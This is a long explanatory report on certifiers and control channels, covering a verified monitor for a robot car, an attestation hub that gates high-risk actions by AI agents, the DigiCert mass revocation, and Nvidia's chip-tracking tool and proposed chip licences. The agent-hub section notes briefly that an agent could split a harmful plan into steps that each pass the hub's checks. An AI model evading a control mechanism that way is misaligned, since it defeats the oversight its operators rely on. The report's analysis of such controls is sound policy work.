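The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted the evidence when the path behind the confetti was clear. It rejected the evidence when the team altered the computer so that it wrongly discarded the points on the cables. The team also proved that the monitor's 32 lines of code met their specification. The software that produced the evidence had 2,162 lines. A certifier could thoroughly examine a program as small as the monitor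 and let the maker keep changing the rest.

The proof has limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, could miss a tall but very thin object, and still relies on the sensors. A bug in the main computer could also produce poor evidence on an empty road and stop the car unnecessarily. They accept that this is a problem when stopping is risky.

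Glass would probably defeat this version too. Laser light can pass through a clean pane and reflect from the wall behind it. The monitor would receive genuine, signed points, all at a safe distance, and allow the robot to drive into the bus shelter. A sensor that uses sound might detect the pane, but somebody would first have to anticipate the problem. The monitor also works the same way whether or not the robot has a certificate, so somebody else has to respond when the certificate is withdrawn.

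### Refusing a robot, or an agent's action

The lift controller is the simplest example of a relying party that stops something, but its refusal reaches no further than the lift doors.

Software can give relying parties more reach, because an AI agent usually has to go through somebody else's system to do anything important. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, builds on this. The agent may plan as it likes, but it holds no credentials for actions that its organisation has classed as high-risk. To carry one out, it applies to a separate program called the hub:

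1. The agent declares what it wants to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for that request and a list of the attestations it requires.
2. The agent collects them from independent sources. Each source checks one fact and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and makes sure that nothing is missing.
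4. It applies a fixed rule to the facts. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses.

To release new software, for example, an agent might need proof from three sources that the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code, that two reviewers approved the change, and that a security scan found no serious flaws. The identifier stops the agent from reusing last week's proof for today's release.

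A certifier could be one of those sources. It would attest that the agent's certificate still holds, and stop attesting if it withdrew the certificate. Every high-risk action that required the attestation would then fail, but the agent could still read documents and write drafts. The certifier would have no direct access to the agent, so this would remain informational certification. If the certifier also ran the hub, it would decide on each action itself, which would give it a control channel.

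Salfeld-Nebgen offers a working prototype and examples, but no measurements of how well the design prevents harm. He acknowledges that a source can sign something false, that a fact can change before its attestation expires, and that an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass. Because the hub refuses whenever an attestation is missing, an outage at any source blocks every action that needs it. If an action needs three sources that are each available 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, it will be blocked for about 26 hours a year. That may be tolerable for releasing software, but when a patient needs a prescription tonight, the hospital would want a doctor who can act without the hub.

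### Orders from a public authority

Only a public authority can ban a machine outright and back the ban with force, and it doesn't need a radio link to the machine to do so. The FAA's licence for Starship covered a single launch, so after that launch failed, the FAA could block the next flight by refusing to permit it. To fly again, SpaceX had to apply for a modified licence and show that it had carried out the corrective actions it had adopted. The final investigation report listed 63 of them, including more testing of the flight safety system.

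Robots that operate every day have no such natural pause, so somebody has to order them to stop. California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks may be quick for an agency that has to establish what happened, but it is a long time to leave a fleet with a known fault in service. An emergency power like the one California's governor has proposed would shorten the wait but would mean acting on less evidence.

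When a high-risk AI system needs outside certification under the European Union's AI Act, the certifying body can suspend or withdraw the certificate, while market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, can order the system off the market. This division means the certifier doesn't have to judge its own interventions, but it does have to hand its findings to the authority. If it emails them on Friday evening and nobody at the authority reads them until Monday, the system can keep running all weekend. The two bodies should agree in advance on a telephone number, a form for the evidence and a deadline for a decision.

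### How a notice became a shutdown at DigiCert

Notice that a certificate is no longer valid can have nearly the same effect as an order to stop the system that relies on it, as the web certifier DigiCert found in July 2024. DigiCert checks that an applicant controls a website's name before it issues a certificate. In one method, the applicant adds a random value from DigiCert to the name's public records (DigiCert, 2024). For some applicants, DigiCert had left out an underscore that belonged at the start of that value. Under industry rules, it had 24 hours to revoke every certificate that relied on the faulty check. This affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to a message on a network operators' mailing list, *Digicert revoking certain certs failing CNAME validation* (2024).

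When DigiCert revoked some of its customers' certificates, it could not switch off the websites that used them. But browsers and the programs that businesses use to exchange data can refuse to connect to a site once they detect that its certificate has been revoked. Customers had a day to install new certificates before other people's software began to treat the old ones as untrustworthy. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned in *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) of possible disruption to websites, services and applications.

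One DigiCert customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs websites through which American employees manage health benefits. It sued DigiCert for breach of contract and obtained a temporary restraining order, which postponed the revocation of its certificates by up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. A court grants such an order only if it expects the applicant to suffer irreparable harm and to have a good chance of winning the case, and if fairness and the public interest also favour it. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), Alegeus addressed these conditions by arguing that millions of people would have trouble reaching their health accounts, that the company would face penalties and lawsuits, that DigiCert would lose nothing by waiting, and that the whole problem was DigiCert's mistake.

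The presentation also includes the replies that customers have to accept that a certifier may revoke a certificate immediately when the industry's rules require it, that the court had not seen all the contract documents, and that nobody had explained to the court why the public benefits from prompt revocation. The engineer quoted at the start of the presentation feared that unprepared customers would use such court orders "en masse" to escape security rules.

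Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, reported how the company's plan failed. DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. It learned of Alegeus's application the next morning and of the court's order at 19:01. At 19:52 it postponed the deadline for everyone to 3 August. The order probably made the postponement easier but doesn't seem to have been the main cause, because DigiCert had been discussing the danger to critical services with browser makers and customers since the early hours. DigiCert (2024) told customers that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting services.

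The company then tried to work out which customers needed more time. It had no record of this because it had not planned to allow exceptions. Once it began allowing them, it received so many requests that its staff stopped reviewing them after a day and gave nearly everyone until the final deadline. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for fraud, and others said they never received it. Most had no software that could replace certificates automatically.

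One engineer wrote in the discussion below the report that the affair would have gone better if DigiCert had revoked all the affected certificates at once and told customers afterwards. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it might also have cut people off from their health accounts because of a missing underscore. The report doesn't estimate how much the four extra days harmed web users' security, so comparing the two harms is guesswork. Google's Chrome team, which usually presses for prompt revocation, agreed that customers had faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure.

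A robot certifier could end up in the same position without asking for more power. Suppose 2,000 lifts are set to exclude any robot that has lost its certificate, the operator's insurance lapses when the certificate does, and the city bans uninsured robots. The certifier could then take 500 robots off the street within hours by signing one notice. If the notice were a mistake, the operator would still lose $50,000 a day until somebody corrected it. The certifier therefore needs some of the same restraints as the holder of a stop button, even though the robots would have time to drive home.

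### Safeguards on a withdrawal

Many bad outcomes at DigiCert came from having only two certificate statuses, valid and revoked. A robot certifier could publish more, such as valid, restricted, suspended and withdrawn, and each building owner could decide beforehand how to treat robots with each status. At two serious collisions a day and $20,000 each, the faulty update does $40,000 of harm a day, while idling the fleet costs $50,000 a day. If keeping the robots away from glass meant a tenth fewer deliveries and nine tenths fewer collisions, the restriction would cost $5,000 a day and prevent $36,000 of harm. A city should at least have that option, though it might still prefer a full stop because the people near a bus shelter never agreed to the risk and the lost income belongs to the company.

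How much notice the operator gets should depend on the danger. If a fault could injure somebody within hours, the new status should apply immediately. If a document is missing, a month's notice does little harm and gives the operator no reason to go to court. The operator's other contracts must also leave it free to comply. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) reports that Alegeus told the court it had hundreds of clients to coordinate and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. A robot operator that has promised a hospital thirty days' warning of any interruption will have the same problem, so the certification contract should forbid such promises.

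The notice should include a machine-readable reason, and the certifier has to say when the error is its own. DigiCert's customers had done nothing wrong, yet their certificates would have gone on the same list as those of fraudsters. With more evidence at the start, many of them might have avoided revocation. A member of the Chrome team suggested that if a certifier had confirmed a name by three methods and one later proved faulty, the other two might make revocation unnecessary. Similarly, a robot that had passed two independent braking tests could keep its certificate if one test turned out to be flawed.

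An operator that disputes a decision needs somewhere to appeal other than a court that has never seen the scheme's rules. Mozilla's current policy lets certifiers appeal its decisions to a committee of senior Firefox staff, whose ruling is final. A robot scheme would do better with a panel from outside the certifier, which should have to rule within, say, 48 hours. Restrictions based on danger should stay in force during the appeal, but those based on paperwork can wait for the ruling. Anyone could still sue, but a judge may be less inclined to intervene if a fair and fast appeal is under way.

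Someone also has to decide on exceptions. When DigiCert asked the Chrome team about a delay, the team replied that it had no authority to waive the industry's rules and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. So the company that had made the mistake also decided how long to take to correct it. It could not have reviewed requests in time anyway. If one customer in ten had asked for more time and each request had taken half an hour, ten reviewers would have needed 34 hours. Operators should therefore register critical uses when they apply for certification. A hospital that receives blood samples by robot could agree in advance that the robot may keep running for up to a day after a suspension if a porter accompanies it.

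The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025), which 29 of 30 voting certifiers supported and none opposed, has since required web certifiers to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. The plan must state when it takes effect, who does what and how customers will be told. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* provides a template. With the operator's agreement, a robot certifier could run a more realistic test by putting ten robots on the list one quiet morning and timing how long the lifts take to refuse them.

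### Withdrawing 500 certificates

Suppose the certifier approved software version 5.3 last month and has now learned that robots running it can't detect glass. With hourly status lists and a one-day freshness limit at the lifts, the withdrawal could run like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | Two of the certifier's officers confirm the fault. They phone the operator and the city. |
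| 14:05 | The certifier publishes an extra status list that marks all 500 certificates as restricted. The stated reason is that the robots can't detect glass and that the certifier's test missed this. |
| 14:20 | The operator must have acknowledged the notice. If it hasn't, the certifier suspends all 500 certificates and asks the city to act. |
| 15:00 | Lifts with a working connection have the new status. Buildings with glass lobbies refuse new arrivals. Every lift still lets robots out. |
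| 16:05 | The operator must show that each robot is parked or on a route without glass. The certifier suspends the certificates of the rest. |
| Wednesday 14:00 | Lifts that lost their connection just before the notice reach their freshness limit and refuse all robots. |
| Thursday 14:05 | The appeal panel must have ruled on any objection. |
| Friday | The certifier finishes testing version 5.4, issues new certificates and withdraws the old ones. |

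Requiring two officers makes it harder for one mistaken or bribed employee to idle the fleet. Without the rule about letting robots out, a lift could block them in both directions and trap dozens upstairs, some carrying other people's parcels.

The certifier issues new certificates on Friday instead of removing the restriction on the old ones, because removing it could cause a delay. A lift with a poor connection might still have Thursday's list, which marks the old certificates as restricted. The new certificates have different numbers that aren't on that list, so the lift can admit the repaired robots straight away.

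If the operator cooperates, the fleet has roughly a 15 percent chance of another serious collision in the two hours before the last robot parks. If everybody had to wait five days, as DigiCert's customers did, the fleet would average ten collisions and $200,000 of harm.

An operator that ignores the notice would start to forfeit its deposit and lose its deliveries to every building that checks certificates. Its robots would still be on the street, so the city would have to order the operator to stop. If that failed, the city would have to collect the robots. If four crews could each pick up five robots an hour, clearing all 500 would take 25 hours.

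## Judging a claim of no control: the dispute over AI chips

Suppose the robot certifier tells the operator that it only receives reports and can't stop anything. The operator would be wise to check, because Unitree's customers didn't know their robot dogs had a remote-access service.

A similar claim is at the centre of an American dispute over AI chips. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors (GPUs) for AI, has a tool called Fleet Intelligence that reports which chips a data centre has and whether anyone has tampered with them. It can also help show where the chips are. Nvidia says the tool can't change how a chip works. A congressman wants chips that won't start without a licence.

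### Seven questions to ask

These questions apply to any scheme that claims to be informational. Here the delivery robots carry a small program that reports to the certifier:

1. Can the program write to the machine? It should be able to read the robot's speed but not set it. Ideally the robot's operating system denies it permission to change anything, because a program that merely contains no such command could gain one in its next version.
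2. Who can update the program? If the certifier can install a new version without asking the operator, it could turn a reporting tool into a stop button overnight.
3. Does anything stop when a certificate lapses? If the motors cut out, the certifier can halt the robot by doing nothing.
4. Does another component act automatically on the result? The certifier may send only the word "fail", but if the maker's motor controller obeys that word, it works as a command.
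5. Can outsiders inspect the code? They also need to confirm that the published code is what the robot runs, for example by compiling it themselves and comparing hashes.
6. What happens when the certifier is disconnected? A robot that stops after a day without contact depends on the certifier, whatever the contract says.
7. Can supply, support or partner status do the work of a switch? If the certifier also sold the only batteries that fit, the operator might obey it without any command.

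The operator can answer several of these questions by putting a robot on a bench, unplugging the network, setting the clock to the day after the certificate expires, feeding in a "fail" and seeing whether the wheels still turn. It is important to test future dates, which Mozilla's engineers had never done with Firefox. A bench test can reveal a control channel but can't rule one out, because a hidden command may work only for someone with the right key. Inspecting the code reduces that doubt but doesn't entirely remove it.

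### How Fleet Intelligence checks a chip

Nvidia is a vendor, not an independent certifier. It designs and sells the chips and judges the evidence about them, so under ISO/IEC's definitions its statements about them are declarations. It also has a commercial interest in the results. The case is still useful for testing a claim of no control.

A customer installs a program called an agent on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent streams readings on power, temperature, errors and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. For the integrity check, the GPU measures its firmware, the built-in software that starts it up, and signs the result with a key that traces back to Nvidia. The agent passes this evidence to another Nvidia service, which compares it with the values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. In remote attestation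 terms, Nvidia is the endorser, the reference value provider and the verifier.

The signature also identifies the chip, which a visual inspection may fail to do. American prosecutors allege that people associated with the server maker Super Micro diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The alleged scheme used dummy server shells, which can't sign anything, and the real machines travelled on after the inspections. However, the signed check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation but can't verify it this way. Hopper includes the H100, which vendors in Shenzhen were selling openly, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

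Location is harder to establish than identity. Satellite signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and easy to fake, so researchers favour timing a signal instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time taken sets a limit on the distance:

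greatest possible distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of the landmark. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to forward the challenge to Shenzhen, a trick that might fool a lift controller, but the reply would still take at least 17 milliseconds.

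The method can't prove that a chip is far away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, and busy networks delay them further, so a chip next door to the landmark may also take 20 milliseconds to reply. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps. A chip that doesn't reply may be on its way to China, or it may be broken.

Whether the measured delay can be trusted depends on who measures it. If the landmark does, the operator can add delay but can't remove any. If the operator's own server does, a dishonest operator can report any figure it likes, and a genuine chip's signature on that figure doesn't make it true. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese account based on a report in The Register, reports that Fleet Intelligence collects network delay along with temperature and power, and signs all of it with a certificate built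 into the chip. Nvidia's technical introduction to the tool explains how customers group machines by location but doesn't mention timing. Neither account makes clear whether the customer could falsify the delay.

Accuracy also limits what the method can detect. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to detect a move to a warehouse across town.

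Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, has proposed putting the landmark inside the data centre. In a talk published as *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he suggested that a locked-down iPhone connected to the building's network could serve as the landmark, because satellites can locate it. A chip that replied within 10 microseconds would have to be within a mile, since light travels 3 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip of 1.5 kilometres each way. Checking 100,000 GPUs one at a time, at 10 microseconds each, would take about a second. But somebody would have to install and guard a trusted device in every data centre, including those whose owners are under suspicion.

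### What Nvidia says the tool cannot do

When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, it described an opt-in service that provides read-only data and can't modify a GPU's configuration or operation. It added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. The seven questions show how far those assurances go:

| Question | Nvidia's account | What a buyer still has to check |
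|---|---|---|
| Can it write to the system? | The agent is read-only | Whether the operating system would block a change, or the agent just doesn't attempt one |
| Who can update it? | The customer installs it | Whether new versions install themselves |
| Does anything stop on expiry? | The GPUs have no kill switch | How a test server behaves with its date set forward |
| Does anything act on the result? | Failures appear in alerts and reports | Whether the data centre's own software shuts out a chip that fails |
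| Can outsiders inspect the code? | The agent is open source | Whether the installed agent matches the published code, and how Nvidia's own servers judge the evidence |
| What happens on disconnection? | The agent only collects data | Whether chips keep working after a month offline, and whether missing reports breach a contract |
| Can supply act as a switch? | Some customers must now use the tool | What happens to a customer who refuses |

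Outsiders have checked some of the technology behind the tool. Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of delay-based location on H100 chips, and independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into them. Neither finding establishes that the agent is read-only. Nvidia's announcement of the finished product quotes a satisfied customer, the cloud company Lambda, but this testimonial can't replace an audit. Still, anyone can read the agent's code and compare its output with Nvidia's promises, which is far more than Unitree offered the owners of its robot dogs.

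Nvidia may also be able to control the chips without using the agent. It writes the firmware for its GPUs and decides which versions pass the integrity check, which is meant to ensure that each chip's configuration is up to date and has not been tampered with. Suppose Nvidia released firmware that slowed chips down in certain countries and then stopped accepting the previous version. A customer who had to pass the check would have to install the new firmware, even though the agent had changed nothing. There is no sign that Nvidia has done this, and customers could refuse the update, though they would then fail the check. Still, because this is possible, a buyer should examine every route by which the vendor's software reaches the machine, including those not described as part of the monitoring scheme.

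### From an option to a condition of supply

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in 2026, free of charge. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia then learned that they had to enrol in it to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited Bloomberg. The tool was otherwise still voluntary at that point. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips.

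On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool will verify the identity and location of the neoclouds' chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that it had not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

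Companies may adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool without being forced to. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) asked Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at a computer supplier with customers in Malaysia, about the tool. He replied that if promising to use it helped his customers get approval for chips, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

Nvidia has already cut off one customer, Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company under American investigation over suspected chip smuggling, which it denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed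 smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware had earlier quoted him as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs. The blocked inspections and the count may concern different shipments or dates, but a regulator would want someone other than the seller to count the chips.

Under the definition used here, a control channel needs a path to the running system. Nvidia's power over supply doesn't provide one, so Fleet Intelligence, which is read-only, is still an informational tool. The no-sale list didn't affect the chips Megaspeed already had. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 GPUs and replaces 2,000 each year. If it could buy no more and kept retiring old ones at the same rate, it would still have 8,000 after a year and 5,000 after two and a half, whereas a kill switch could shut them all down in a minute.

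The threat of losing future orders can work much faster than the loss would. A company that has borrowed money for a half-built data centre can't wait two years for chips, so it may do whatever Nvidia asks the same day. But a shell company that planned to buy one shipment, send it to China and disappear has no future orders to lose. The threat therefore puts more pressure on honest companies than on the smugglers who prompted it. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a smuggler, but only if it recognises the company as one.

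Withholding support would bring the vendor closer to control. If Nvidia stopped issuing security fixes for chips it had already sold, a customer might soon consider them too risky to use. A vendor that calls its scheme informational should therefore promise to keep supplying security fixes whatever the check finds. It should also publish its reasons for refusing new sales and offer an appeal.

Governments can restrict supply too. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). If a Fleet Intelligence report showed a chip missing, officials could refuse a licence for the next shipment. But they would have to decide under a published rule, whereas a customer that Nvidia drops has only its contract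 to rely on.

Someone other than Nvidia could do the checking. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the landmarks and the servers that receive the reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. This arrangement would also keep commercial information from the seller. Fleet Intelligence shows how heavily a customer uses its GPUs, so a salesperson with access to that data would know which customers were about to need more and could hold out for a higher price.

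### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported chips without giving anyone a way to disable the chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster was one of the sponsors, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version. Chipmakers would have to track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, The Standard reported.

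The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the kind of check. According to Infobae, the options are site inspections, sworn declarations by companies and signals from the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill, and accepts "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits have to be unannounced, because a company that knows the date can move things around beforehand. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest the objection is sound.

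The bill does well on most of the seven questions. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that a draft of the bill avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process". That phrase might allow somebody to disable a chip after a hearing. The bill's scheme is informational, but Foster also said in his talk that the bill called for a study of a stronger measure, time-limited licences, without requiring them.

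The industry has mainly objected that the tracking might not work. In July 2025 trade bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, asked for a full review of feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster told the magazine, however, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

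The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, complains of a catch-22 in which the trade bodies want proof that the technology works at global scale before anyone deploys it, but only deployment can supply that proof. The group also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

Both sides have a point, because a method can work well on a few chips and still produce too many false alarms on a million. Suppose the authorities check a million chips a day, and network congestion makes 0.1 percent of the honest ones reply too slowly. Investigators would get 1,000 false leads every day. If they acted only when a chip failed two days running, and the delays were random, they would get about one a day. But the delays aren't random, and one overloaded cable could make every chip in a data centre look suspicious for a week. CSET recommends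 a trial period, which would show how often this happens and let companies try different methods before the department settled on any.

Cost looks like a weaker objection. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that the firmware update would cost perhaps less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 new landmarks would be needed, each costing about $25,000 a year. The landmarks would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET is more cautious overall, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

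CSET's researchers assessed whether five broad kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals and physical inspections passed, as Jacob Feldgoise explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Simulations depend on their assumptions, and CSET warns that the method has significant shortcomings that people have not taken seriously enough. It expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end it.

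How useful that is depends on the amount of smuggling, which nobody knows. Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but such estimates rely on guesses about undetected smuggling. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that tracking makes sense only while the American government wants to keep the chips out of China, and it has already allowed sales of some of them.

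As of 4 December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to remove another chip measure from that year's bill.

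Eastland describes the current text as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. If the Commerce Department accepts inventory monitoring alone, Nvidia may be able to satisfy the law with Fleet Intelligence largely unchanged, and would then be checking on its own sales. CSET concluded that inventory tools fall short on security.

### Chips that check their own licence

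Knowing that a chip is in Shenzhen doesn't stop anyone there from using it. Foster's original plan, which Reuters described before he introduced the bill, would have had regulators make rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act kept only the tracking. Foster now plans a separate bill that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before going into service.

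In his 2025 talk he described a way of doing this without a permanent connection, called offline licensing. The licence is a signed file, much like the robots' certificates. Foster's outline leaves out some of the details, but a chip that used such a licence would need to go through roughly these steps each time it started:

1. Read the licence, which names the chip and gives an expiry date.
2. Check the signature against the licensing authority's public key, which the maker put in the chip at the factory.
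3. Compare the name in the licence with the chip's own identity, so that one licence can't serve a thousand chips.
4. Compare the expiry date with a trusted timer in the GPU module, since the owner could set an ordinary clock back.
5. Start normally if everything matches, and otherwise refuse.

With a six-month licence, a chip smuggled the day after a renewal would work in China for almost six months. If chips were smuggled at random times, they would work for three months on average. One-month licences would cut the average to about two weeks, but owners would have to renew twelve times a year instead of twice.

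The chip checks its licence when it starts, so a chip already running when its licence expires can keep running until its next restart. A smuggler could put off restarting for months, but would have to skip any security updates that need a restart. The designer could add an hourly check, but if an honest customer's renewal got lost, that check would stop jobs that the start-up check would have let finish.

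Honest owners also need spare time to renew in case the authority fails. The formula for the lift's freshness limit applies here, with the licence's life in place of the limit. If an owner renews a six-month licence every month, its chips can keep working for five months without contact with the authority. If the owner waits until the licence expires, as in the simplest reading of Foster's outline, a failure at the authority that day could make every chip that restarts unusable.

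Foster acknowledged that he had not fully resolved one obstacle. The chip needs a secure boot process that allows only approved firmware to run and that nobody can bypass. Otherwise a smuggler could install firmware that skips the licence check. Foster said that Nvidia's public manuals seemed inconsistent about whether a debugging mode allows such a bypass. The chip must also block older firmware with known flaws. And if the trusted timer ran only while the chip had power, the weeks a smuggled chip spent unpowered in a crate wouldn't count towards the six months.

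Nobody can send such a chip a command, and it may have no network connection. But whoever issues the licences still has a control channel, as with a robot whose motors cut out when its certificate expires. Foster proposes that the democracies that control the important steps in making AI chips should issue the licences.

Foster also wants to use the licences for much more than preventing smuggling. Owners would have to renew them every six months, and the authority could ask what they were doing with their chips. If somebody as powerful as Elon Musk stopped reporting, officials could raise it at the next renewal. He said his long-term aim was for international AI safety conferences to discuss the conditions for getting a licence. This wider use is a large part of the appeal for people who want governments to supervise powerful AI. But the conditions could easily grow, which matters to anyone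 who supports the licences only as a way to enforce export rules.

### Nvidia's objection, and who would hold the keys

In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposes this kind of control. It points out that Nvidia's GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and compares building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government introduced in 1993, with spare keys that would let officials read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the device, and Nvidia argues that the existence of official access was enough to damage confidence in the system.

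Many of these arguments concern features hidden from the user, but Foster's licences would be public. The licences also couldn't stop a machine that was already running, so a better comparison might be a car that won't start when its registration has expired. A hospital would still have a serious problem if the power failed on the night its licence lapsed, because its machines wouldn't restart. Nvidia's statement also objects to any permanent control that users can't turn off, which would include the licences. Its argument about single points of failure applies too, because a thief with the authority's private key could license every smuggled chip.

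Nvidia endorsed an alternative: optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description in December 2025, but it will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia can still maintain that the software cannot interfere with a chip.

That distinction may not reassure Beijing. Transformer links the Chinese authorities' concerns to the proposed tracking law, and points out that timing a signal requires neither a kill switch nor a back door. But a foreign government can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden features, and one of the bill's sponsors wants chips that stop working without permission from a group of American allies. Critics of the bill warn that this suspicion could push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips are behind Nvidia's in quality and volume. The tracking would then reduce the American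 influence it was meant to protect.

Foster believes that distrust of Washington is widespread among scientists abroad, so he proposes splitting the licensing key among several countries. If six countries each held a share, any four might be able to issue a licence together. No single government could issue or withhold licences, and the system would still work if one country, such as Taiwan, lost its share in a war.

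If any k of n countries can issue a licence, k of them must collude to license smuggled chips, but only n − k + 1 can block every renewal by refusing. When four of six must approve, that means four to issue improperly and three to block. Requiring five would make improper licences harder to obtain, but any two countries could then let every chip licence in the world lapse. A stop command could safely require all six to agree, because nothing would happen if they disagreed. With licences, a long enough disagreement would shut the chips down.

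Foster has said he will introduce his licensing bill in 2027, so there is no text yet specifying how long a licence would last or who would sign it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), his party will have majorities in the new Congress of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities would fall short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump.
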